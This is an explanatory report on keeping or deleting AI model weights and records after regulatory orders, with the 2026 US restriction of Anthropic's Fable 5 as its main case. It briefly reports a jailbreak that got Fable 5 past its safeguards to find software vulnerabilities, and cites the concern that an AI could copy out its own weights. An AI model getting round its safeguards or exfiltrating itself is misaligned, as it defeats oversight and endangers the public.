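# Preserving AI Model Weights and Records After a Regulatory Order, and Verifying Compliance

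## What a restriction order on an AI system requires

A restriction order is a binding instruction from a public authority to a company to withdraw an AI model, stop running it, or limit who may use it or for what. The authority or a court may later need some of the company's files and records, so someone has to decide what the company must keep. Someone also has to find a way to confirm that the company obeyed, since outsiders cannot see into the machines that run the model.

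Both problems arose in practice in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce restricted two models made by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. According to *License to Model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

### What a model consists of

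A language model is a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the numbers learned in training. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that there are billions of weights and that anyone with enough computing power can use them to run a copy of the model. A much smaller body of code, the architecture, specifies how a computer combines the weights with the user's text.

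A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment. Developers save checkpoints throughout training, partly so that a hardware failure does not erase weeks of work. Copying a checkpoint, like copying any other file, leaves the original unchanged and produces a duplicate that works equally well. A company with a popular model usually has many copies, on the servers that run the model for customers, in backups, and sometimes on the equipment of cloud companies that resell the service.

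Serving a model means running its weights to answer requests. A person sends a request through a website or app, and a program sends one through an API (application programming interface). The company's software matches the model name in the request to a group of machines that have the weights loaded, often after a filter has inspected the text. The machines compute an answer and the software sends it back. The system also logs who sent the request, when, which model was used, and in some cases the full exchange. These logs, configuration files, version histories and access records make up the operating records. The user sees only the answer and, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, never the weights, the architecture or the source code.

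To switch off public access, an engineer changes the step that matches a model's name to the machines that run it. Requests then fail or go to a different model. The weights and every checkpoint stay in storage, and the company can reverse the change quickly. Anthropic brought its restricted model Claude Fable 5 back on 1 July 2026, one day after the government lifted its controls, which it could not have done if it had destroyed the model.

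A product name can also cover more than a set of weights. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests and answers. A company can change what a product will do by replacing a classifier, without changing the underlying model's weights.

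### Five instructions that people confuse

Officials, companies and journalists use words such as "ban", "pull" and "shut down" for different commands. The table distinguishes five of these commands by what would count as compliance with each.

| Instruction | What must be true for the company to have obeyed | What the company may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | Every file and record in scope still exists, unaltered, for as long as the duty lasts | Run and sell the model |
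| Suspend access | No request from the excluded people reaches the model by any route while the order lasts | Keep the weights, use the model internally, serve everyone else |
| Withdraw from the market | The company offers the model to no customer, directly or through resellers | Keep the weights and use the model internally |
| Stop all use | No machine under the company's control runs the model, whether for customers, staff or research | Keep the weights in storage |
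| Delete | No copy of the weights remains with the company or its suppliers, including checkpoints and backups | Keep records about the model, unless the order covers those too |

A customer who loses access to a model cannot tell whether the company has suspended it, withdrawn it, halted all use of it or deleted it, because the model stops responding in every case. These actions differ in what happens inside the company, which also holds most of the evidence.

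Suspending a model is hard because requests can reach it by many routes. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised business customers to check model names, aliases, routing logic and fallback behaviour for anything that still pointed to the two models. It also warned that an outside provider might keep routing requests to a suspended model unless the customer intervened. Withdrawal, a measure available to the European Commission under the European Union's AI Act, means the company stops offering the model to anyone. If the company has published the weights, withdrawal does not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

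A halt to all use restricts a company more than either, since AI companies use their own models to write code, test safeguards and help build successors. A regulator who wants to stop this internal use has to say so, because an order about customers doesn't cover it. Finally, deletion can conflict with preservation. A company that erases a model just after a suspension order has stopped serving it, but may also have destroyed the evidence for or against the regulator's reasons.

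### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, can use such a letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without public rulemaking.

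Lutnick wrote that until further notice Anthropic must apply for a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transfer that needed a licence:

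- sending the model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- passing it on within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States

For individuals, "foreign person" means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

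CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* noted that the order did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for every customer that evening. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Accounts of the deadline differ. HSF Kramer reported that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), a source close to the company said the 90-minute deadline was part of a request to pull Fable 5, made in an initial phone call. Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect citizenship and nationality data, which HSF Kramer read as a step towards being able to comply more narrowly.

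It was also unclear what the order required. If it covered only the weights, Anthropic could have complied by keeping the files in the United States and away from foreign staff, and the public could have kept using Fable 5. If it covered any use of the running model, a single prompt from a Canadian customer would have violated it. Anthropic adopted the broader reading, though several lawyers doubted that the law supports it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export, and adds that Congress was still considering a bill to extend the bureau's authority to remote access. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful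 Models*, thought the letter was so poorly drafted that it might not restrict API or chatbot access at all. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds. The government lifted the controls a week later, so Anthropic had to decide for itself which reading to follow while the order was in force.

The Commerce Department lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 alone, and only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable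 5 remained restricted. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work on Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, although both names refer to the same underlying model. An inspector who found those weights on a server could not have judged compliance without also knowing which safeguards surrounded them and who was logged in.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the commitments Lutnick recorded in return: Anthropic would detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and inform it of malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

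### The government's reasons and the company's objections

In the letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but he gave no factual reason. Officials said afterwards that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards, and had used it to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon. On this account, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and Anthropic had refused. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a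 House hearing in July that the bureau had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Kessler also said that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix anything. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5,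 could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report.

That last result is the strongest evidence on the company's side, but it comes from the company's own tests, and the government published no competing evaluation. Four members of Congress asked for the underlying technical reports in a letter of 18 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The disagreement is about what one version of Fable 5, running with one version of its classifiers, produced in response to certain prompts. Settling it now would require those same versions of the model and classifiers. The public version can't be used because Anthropic has since added a classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

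### What the record shows about preservation and checking

Published accounts of the three letters describe a licence requirement, an application procedure, penalties, exemptions and commitments, but no demand that Anthropic keep weights, classifiers, logs or internal documents. Any duty to keep them would have had to come from elsewhere, such as the general record-keeping rules of export law.

The gap could have led to the loss of the logs. Anthropic had introduced 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could study jailbreaks. The public had used the model for three days before the order, from 9 to 12 June. If the company deletes such data after 30 days, the whole record of that use would have been gone by 12 July. The controls ended on 30 June, before any of this data was 30 days old, but a six-week dispute would have continued past the deletion date.

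The record also contains no sign that anyone checked whether Anthropic had obeyed. Commerce carried out one technical examination, in which researchers from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The researchers were testing the repair, not whether foreign nationals had lost access. Their tests suggest that someone was running Fable 5 while it was closed to the public, since it is hard to test a model's safeguards thoroughly without the model. The order allowed that, provided no unlicensed foreign person took part. In its statements of 12 and 30 June, Anthropic did not explain how it kept foreign staff away from the models.

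Officials may have asked for more in private. In a letter dated 3 August, five senators complained that the two sides had negotiated "outside of public view" and asked how the administration records the model changes it agrees on with a company (U.S. Senate, 2026). Spencer Fane described the specific terms of the June commitments as undisclosed. The government can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks those terms, but it has published no method for checking whether Anthropic is complying.

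A later investigator of this case would want the company to have kept the weights, the classifiers from before and after the change, the prompts and answers in the Amazon report, the logs of those three days, and a record of who could reach the models and when. Any customer could confirm that Fable 5 was unavailable to the public by trying to use it. But only Anthropic's own records, or someone with access to its systems, could show whether a foreign engineer opened it inside the company on 15 June.

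## When a company must keep its files and records

No published letter required Anthropic to keep anything about Fable 5 in June 2026, so whether the company could delete material depended on laws already in force. A preservation duty is a legal obligation not to delete or alter material that an authority or court may need. Some apply all the time, and others begin when a lawsuit looks likely. An official can also impose one through a retention order, which requires a named company to keep specified material until a stated date.

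Any preservation duty has five parts: a trigger (the event that starts it), a scope (the material it covers), a duration, a holder (whoever must obey it), and a penalty for failing to comply.

The start date of the duty to preserve records matters most for logs, because companies delete them on a schedule. Suppose a company deletes each day's logs after 30 days, and its model produces a harmful answer on 1 March. If the duty starts when the company learns of the answer, on 20 March, the company has eleven days to switch off deletion. If the duty starts only when a regulator's order arrives, on 10 April, the company will already have deleted the 1 March logs without breaking any rule.

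The table lists the five parts for the main European and American sources. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, with the strictest rules for the largest ones.

| Source | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Holder | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 | Selling or using a high-risk system | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Ten years for documentation, at least six months for logs | Developer; user organisation for logs it controls | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
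| AI Act, Article 73(6) | A serious incident | The system itself | Until the developer informs the authorities | Developer | Set by member states, or as above where the EU's AI Office supervises |
| US export rules, 15 CFR Part 762 | An export or related transaction | Records of the transaction | Five years, or longer if an agency asks for a record | Exporter and other parties | Civil fines; up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations |
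| DSA retention order | A European Commission decision | Documents the Commission specifies | Until a stated date, which it can extend | Very large platform or search engine | Up to 1% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act retention order | An AI Office decision | Data and documents needed to assess compliance | No period in the article | Companies whose AI systems the AI Office supervises | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
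| US litigation duty | Reasonable expectation of a lawsuit | Relevant information | Until the dispute ends | Parties and likely parties | Court measures, up to losing the case |

### Record-keeping rules that need no order

The AI Act's record-keeping articles cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Article 12 requires developers to build these systems to log events automatically throughout their life. Under Article 19, the developer must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for an organisation that uses the system, such as an employer. Article 18 requires the developer to keep technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. This documentation describes how the developer designed, trained and tested the system.

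Someone investigating a harmful decision two years later might therefore find a full description of the system but no log of the decision. The weights could be missing too, because these articles list documents and logs, and a developer could arguably comply with them after erasing the model.

None of these four articles applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, deferred the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Lawmakers deferred the rules because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which describes the proposal before its adoption, gives 2 December 2027 as the latest start for the listed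 high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for certain AI in regulated products. Even then, the rules will cover a general-purpose chatbot such as Fable 5 only if someone offers it for a high-risk use, however powerful it is.

Article 73(6) protects the system itself rather than records about it. After a serious incident, the developer of a high-risk system must investigate, but it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Otherwise, engineers could retrain a model to see whether the fault disappears and overwrite the old version, leaving no one else able to examine the fault. The developer does not need the authorities' permission to go ahead. Because the article refers to investigations, a developer could also argue that it does not cover emergency repairs. The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing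 Article 73, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so the article probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

The American export rules were in force when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5. Part 762 of those rules requires an exporter to keep contracts, correspondence, financial records, licence papers and other records of a transaction for five years. If an agency asks for a record, even informally, the exporter may not destroy it without the agency's written permission, however old it is. An official's phone call asking for particular logs in June 2026 could therefore have barred the company from destroying them without that permission.

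Without such a request, Anthropic's duty to keep its logs depended on whether remote use of a model counts as an export, the same uncertainty that affected its duty to block foreign users. If a prompt from a customer in Canada counts as an export of the model, the log of that prompt is arguably a record of an export, which the company must keep for five years, and deleting it after 30 days would break the rule. If remote use is not an export, as the bureau's older advisory opinions suggest, Part 762 does not require the company to keep the log. On either reading, the rule concerns records of the transaction. An exporter of machine tools must keep the invoice and the licence but does not have to keep a machine, and by the same logic Part 762 would not make an AI company keep a copy of the weights.

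### When a lawsuit is likely

In US federal courts, a company must take reasonable steps to keep relevant information once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if no one has filed a complaint yet. Its lawyers usually send staff a litigation hold, a written instruction to stop deleting certain files, and engineers must also switch off automatic deletion. A company that is not a party to the dispute normally has no such duty until it receives a subpoena.

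Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic information. It applies only if the judge finds that a party should have preserved the information, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that no other source can replace what was lost. If a cloud supplier still has a copy of a company's lost logs, for example, the rule provides no sanction. If the logs cannot be recovered and their loss has harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the parties tell the jury about the missing logs.

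A court may impose the severe sanctions only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party, instruct the jury to presume so, or decide the whole case against the party. A company therefore risks much lighter sanctions if an engineer forgets to turn off a 30-day deletion schedule than if an executive leaves it running to get rid of the logs. The two cases can look identical from outside, because the logs are deleted automatically in both.

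Under US criminal law (18 U.S.C. § 1519), anyone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not yet begun.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

A court can also replace the general duty with a specific order. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for using their articles to train language models. They wanted to know how ChatGPT used those articles in its answers. Much of the evidence was in output logs, which record what the model wrote, and OpenAI was deleting some of them in the normal course of business.

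On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete and to segregate them, which means moving them into a separate store away from ordinary use. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy statutes gave people a right to erase (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*).

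OpenAI objected that the order would make it break its promises to users, who were not parties to the case and had done nothing to bring it about. The order also conflicted with the right to have personal data erased under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation makes an exception for data needed for legal claims, but it is unsettled whether the exception applies to a foreign court's order covering nearly everyone.

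The judge answered that the surviving logs could be a biased sample, because people who delete their conversations may use ChatGPT differently from people who keep them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations reproduce a newspaper article, and that users delete 60 of those 100 but only 90 of the other 900. The publishers would then find 40 such conversations among the remaining 850, or 4.7%, when the true rate was 10%. No one could correct the figure without knowing what the deleted conversations contained. Days later OpenAI asked the judge to reconsider. She refused but left the company free to ask again, because she thought it was too early to judge either the bias in the sample or whether the burden was proportionate.

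The order could preserve only what OpenAI recorded. Some business customers had zero data retention, an arrangement in which the AI company does not store prompts and outputs. OpenAI had no logs of these customers' requests to keep, and it told them that the order did not affect them.

On 9 October 2025 the court approved an agreement between the two sides that ended the continuing duty as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already segregated, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to preserve future logs for a limited set of accounts, which the agreement identified by domain.

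Maatman and colleagues, who advise companies, conclude that courts will not accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting evidence. That fairly describes the orders of May 2025, but the outcome was less one-sided. Months later, the European exclusion resolved much of the privacy objection. Because the parties settled the matter between themselves, the judge never decided the postponed question of whether keeping nearly everyone's deleted conversations was proportionate to what the publishers could learn from them.

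### Retention orders and the Grok case

A retention order arrives on a known date, so there is no argument about whether the company should have foreseen a dispute. The European Commission can issue one to services it designates as very large, on the basis that 10% of the EU's population visits them each month. Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission make such a service retain "all documents deemed to be necessary" to assess its compliance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023) requires the Commission to define the retention period and the scope of the documents, and allows it to extend the period where necessary.

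In early January 2026 the Commission used the power against the social media platform X. Users had been asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. A spokesperson said the order covered "all internal documents and data" about Grok and ran to the end of 2026 (The Brussels Times, *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok*, 2026).

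X had already received a similar order on 17 January 2025. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*, that order covered documents about future changes to the algorithms that choose what users see, and it applied until 31 December 2025 or until the Commission's investigation ended. The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026* describes the Grok order as an expansion of that requirement. The Commission had also been questioning X about Grok's antisemitic output, and CADE Project's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* notes that X's answers had arrived that same week.

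The Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation of the sexualised images when it issued the order. It opened one on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the duty to keep records had begun only with the investigation, X would have been free for most of January to delete internal messages about a scandal already in the news, unless another law prohibited it.

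Early preservation was especially useful here because part of the Commission's case concerns a risk assessment that may not exist. The investigators want to know whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding its functions to the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a report on them. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok as a risk. To show that X made no internal assessment either, the Commission needs some assurance that X has not deleted one, or deleted emails in which staff decided against making one. A retention order can't provide that assurance by itself, but it makes deleting such records after the date of the order an offence. According to Prighter, the fine for disobeying an Article 72 measure, intentionally or through negligence, is up to 1% of worldwide annual turnover.

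The order's weak point is how long it lasts. News reports up to early December 2026 mention no extension, and on 3 December Vergnolle still described the investigation as undecided. Unless the Commission extends the order, it will lapse on 31 December with the case open. X might still be unable to delete records lawfully, since the Commission can fine a company that fails to provide requested information, and French prosecutors have their own inquiry. But X would no longer have a clear duty, addressed to it by name, to keep the records until a stated date.

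It is also not obvious which company holds the files. The DSA binds the company that provides the platform, but an affiliated company, xAI, develops Grok. Vergnolle argues that Grok comes in three variants and is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in its risk assessments. The same argument would help the Commission apply an order to Grok's files. But if only xAI has a file, an order addressed to X may not protect it unless X can control what xAI deletes.

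Two changes in August 2026 brought more AI companies within reach of such orders. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so Article 72 now covers it too. On 2 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act, gained its own power to order retention. Under *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it may oblige a company to retain "all data and documents" that the office deems necessary to assess compliance with the Act, without first opening a formal investigation.

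Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the power applies to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI systems integrated into very large platforms and search engines. A chatbot such as Claude, which runs on its developer's own model, belongs to the first group even though the Commission has not designated it under the DSA.

A company that disobeys an AI Office retention order can face the larger fine in the table. The office can also impose daily penalty payments over matters such as information requests, inspections and corrective action, but the list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75c* doesn't include retention orders. The omission makes some sense, because a daily payment can push a company to hand over a document but can't restore one it has erased. Daily payments could still have been useful against a company that was deleting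 logs day by day.

### The Justice Department's memorandum of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche issued guidance to federal prosecutors on how to judge a company's controls over its use of AI. The guidance covers companies that develop, deploy or use AI, but it does not require them to preserve files or records. The Justice Department wrote that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular record-keeping procedure (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

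The memorandum matters because American prosecutors consider whether a company had a working compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it or on what terms to settle. It adds AI to the existing instructions for that assessment. According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, prosecutors should evaluate whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people did (their instructions, decisions, warnings and actions) and what the AI system did.

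Robinson also reports that Blanche suggests prosecutors ask whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. Suppose an agent changes a contract price, emails the supplier and places an order overnight. The agent's reasoning might be in the AI company's log, the email on the mail server, and the order in the accounting system. A reliable account requires all three records and a way to match them.

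Zero data retention makes that harder, and Blanche says prosecutors should examine whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks. They should also ask whether the company kept other evidence. A hospital may have good reasons for not letting an AI supplier store patients' details, and it can still explain what happened if it keeps its own protected record of the prompts and answers. A trading firm that chose the same setting and kept no records would find its decision harder to defend. It is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat a company that deletes logs to obey a privacy law, and Robinson lists this among the points to watch.

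The guidance therefore gives companies a reason to keep records but does not require them to. Nobody can sue a company for falling short of it, and it does not affect a company that prosecutors never investigate. Leniency also does not always depend on good records. Smalley quotes a passage that lets prosecutors credit a programme that gave AI appropriate attention, even if it failed to prevent misconduct. In the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's task force on the subject, encouraged companies to "monitor impact in real time" and to welcome independent testing.

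Record-keeping matters directly under a restriction order, because wilfully breaking an export restriction is a crime. If the Commerce Department again barred foreign staff from a model and an engineer without a licence opened it, the company would want to show when this happened, what the engineer did, and how quickly someone cut off the access. If the company had set its internal tools to record nothing, prosecutors could count that choice against its compliance programme, even though no rule had forbidden it.

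### Whether "all documents and data" includes the weights

Suppose that in February 2026 X had kept every email, test report and log about Grok, but had overwritten the version of the model that produced the images in December. Would it have broken the retention order?

In ordinary language, weights are data, and the weights of Grok relate to Grok. A recital to the European Commission's 2023 regulation also defines a related term, "database", broadly, as any relevant data assets available to the company, whether or not they are stored in a single database. The purpose of the order also supports including the weights. If X's engineers said that the model's safeguards worked in testing, the Commission could not repeat the test without the old version and its filters and settings.

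X could reasonably reply that Article 72 of the DSA refers to retaining "documents", and that the word "data" comes from a spokesperson's description of the order. The definition of "database" belongs to a different power, which lets the Commission demand access to a company's databases and algorithms. When lawmakers wrote the AI Office's retention power in 2026, they chose "data and documents", which suggests that they knew the difference. A file of numbers that no one can read would also be an unusual kind of document. X could add that the regulation requires the Commission to define the scope, and that a company shouldn't have to guess it under threat of a fine.

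The Commission has the better argument about the version that X's users used, because that version produced the material under investigation. Its argument would be even stronger under the AI Act's wording. The published description of the Grok order does not settle the point, and no court has ruled on it.

Unreleased checkpoints are harder to bring within the order. A checkpoint that no customer used produced none of the images, though it could still matter if, for example, it showed that X had a safer version ready and chose not to release it. But a company may save hundreds or thousands of checkpoints while training one model and delete most of them to free space. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thousand checkpoints would fill two petabytes, or several times that with the extra state needed to resume training. Read literally, "all data"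 would forbid the company to delete any of them for a year, including those of models still in training. Both European retention powers cover only what the authority deems necessary to assess compliance, and it would be hard to justify keeping every checkpoint on that basis.

American law leads to a similar result through different rules. The federal rules on evidence-gathering in civil cases cover "data or data compilations" in any medium, which plainly includes weights, so the dispute is about relevance and burden. In a copyright case, the weights of the released model may be relevant because a model can reproduce passages from its training text, but the thousandth checkpoint of an abandoned experiment probably isn't. The the crime of destroying records, under section 1519, is defined separately. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned a fisherman's conviction under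 that section for throwing undersized fish overboard. The plurality reasoned that a fish was not a "tangible object" under the law because the term meant something used to record or preserve information. A drive full of weights comes much closer to meeting that definition.

An authority can avoid most of this argument by making the order specific. It can name the product and the dates when the public used it, and require the company to keep the weights, filters and settings of every version in use during that period. It can also list any unreleased checkpoints it wants, such as those the company tested for the same fault, and let the company continue its routine deletion of the rest. The company can then also see where the order conflicts with any instruction to delete the model.

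## Whether to keep or destroy the weights of a restricted model

A company cannot both keep a model's weights and delete them at the same time, so a regulator has to choose one or decide which comes first. The choice is harder than for other evidence, such as an email about a faulty model, which is only a record. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can make the model do whatever led to the restriction.

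### Reasons to keep the weights

Investigators can answer some questions only by running the original model. A log can establish that a chatbot explained how to build a weapon, but investigators need the weights to find out how often it would do so again, what caused the answer, and whether a different filter would have blocked it. If the company retrained the model from the same data instead, the new model might lack the fault. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a paper on removing data from trained models, notes that even the order of the training examples affects the final weights and outputs.

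Authorities also make mistakes and change their minds. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency found that the facts it had alleged did not violate the law. Neither reversal proves that the original order was wrong, since Commerce obtained commitments in return and the FTC was carrying out a White House plan to review orders that burden AI. But if either order had required the company to delete its model, lifting the order would not have restored it.

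Deletion can't be undone, and neither can theft, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to keep the weights when the facts are in doubt, but only if a wrongful deletion would be worse or more likely than a theft.

Finally, the company may need the model for its own defence, for example to show that it doesn't behave as the regulator alleges. But the model is also a valuable product, so the company has a motive to exaggerate this need. An authority can therefore limit what the company keeps, since its defence may require one working copy for experts to test but not copies on every server.

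### Reasons to destroy them

The safety argument for destruction is that someone could steal a stored copy or secretly run it. In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues that if an AI has dangerous enough abilities in biological weapons, cybersecurity or self-improvement, keeping its weights may be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or the AI itself could copy them out.

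Deletion removes that danger only if it includes every copy and no similar model is available. If the company still has a more capable successor on its servers, a thief would probably take that instead. If Anthropic was right that eight other models could reproduce the exploit in the Amazon report, destroying Fable 5 would have done little to protect the public. The argument for deletion is much stronger when a model has dangerous abilities that no other model has.

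Another argument for destroying the weights is that it keeps companies from profiting by breaking the law. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, adds that a company would have little reason to obey the law if it could delete the source files once caught and keep the trained model. But a company profits from selling access to a model, using it internally, or training other models on its outputs, not from storing it, and an authority could ban all three uses while keeping a copy as evidence. The argument also does not apply if the company trained the model lawfully, and nobody in the June 2026 dispute alleged that Anthropic had obtained Fable 5's training data improperly.

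Some people also have a legal right to have their personal data erased under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out that the article does not specify how thoroughly data must be deleted. French regulators fined the online retailer Brico Privé €500,000 for deactivating customers' accounts while keeping their data. By the same reasoning, a company that locks away a model containing personal data has probably not erased the data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites an opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, said that authorities may order retraining if a developer processed data unlawfully.

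The right to erasure has an exception for legal claims, so it need not force a company to destroy evidence. The company also may not have to delete the whole model. Unlearning methods try to remove the influence of particular data by adjusting the weights, which takes less computation than retraining. However, *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) concludes that the outputs of a model trained by gradient descent, the usual method for language models, cannot show that data are gone. An edited model can pass every output test while the information remains in its earlier layers. The experiments did not include language models, but the finding gives a regulator reason to doubt a company that offers only output tests as evidence of removal.

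### The FTC's orders to delete models

In several settlements, the FTC has called for the destruction of models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* traces it to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from Facebook users. The agency applied the remedy inconsistently at first. Google paid $170 million and Facebook $5 billion in privacy cases, but neither had to give up any algorithms, according to JOLT Digest. *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021) urged the agency to deprive wrongdoers of technologies they build by unlawfully collecting people's facial data.

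Chopra was writing about Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used facial recognition on customers' photos without the consent it had promised to seek, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set three deletion deadlines, counted from the day the order was issued:

- 30 days for photos and videos from people who had asked to deactivate their accounts
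- 90 days for face embeddings (numerical descriptions of a face) made without the person's express consent
- 90 days for "affected work product", meaning any model or algorithm developed wholly or partly with biometric information from the app's users

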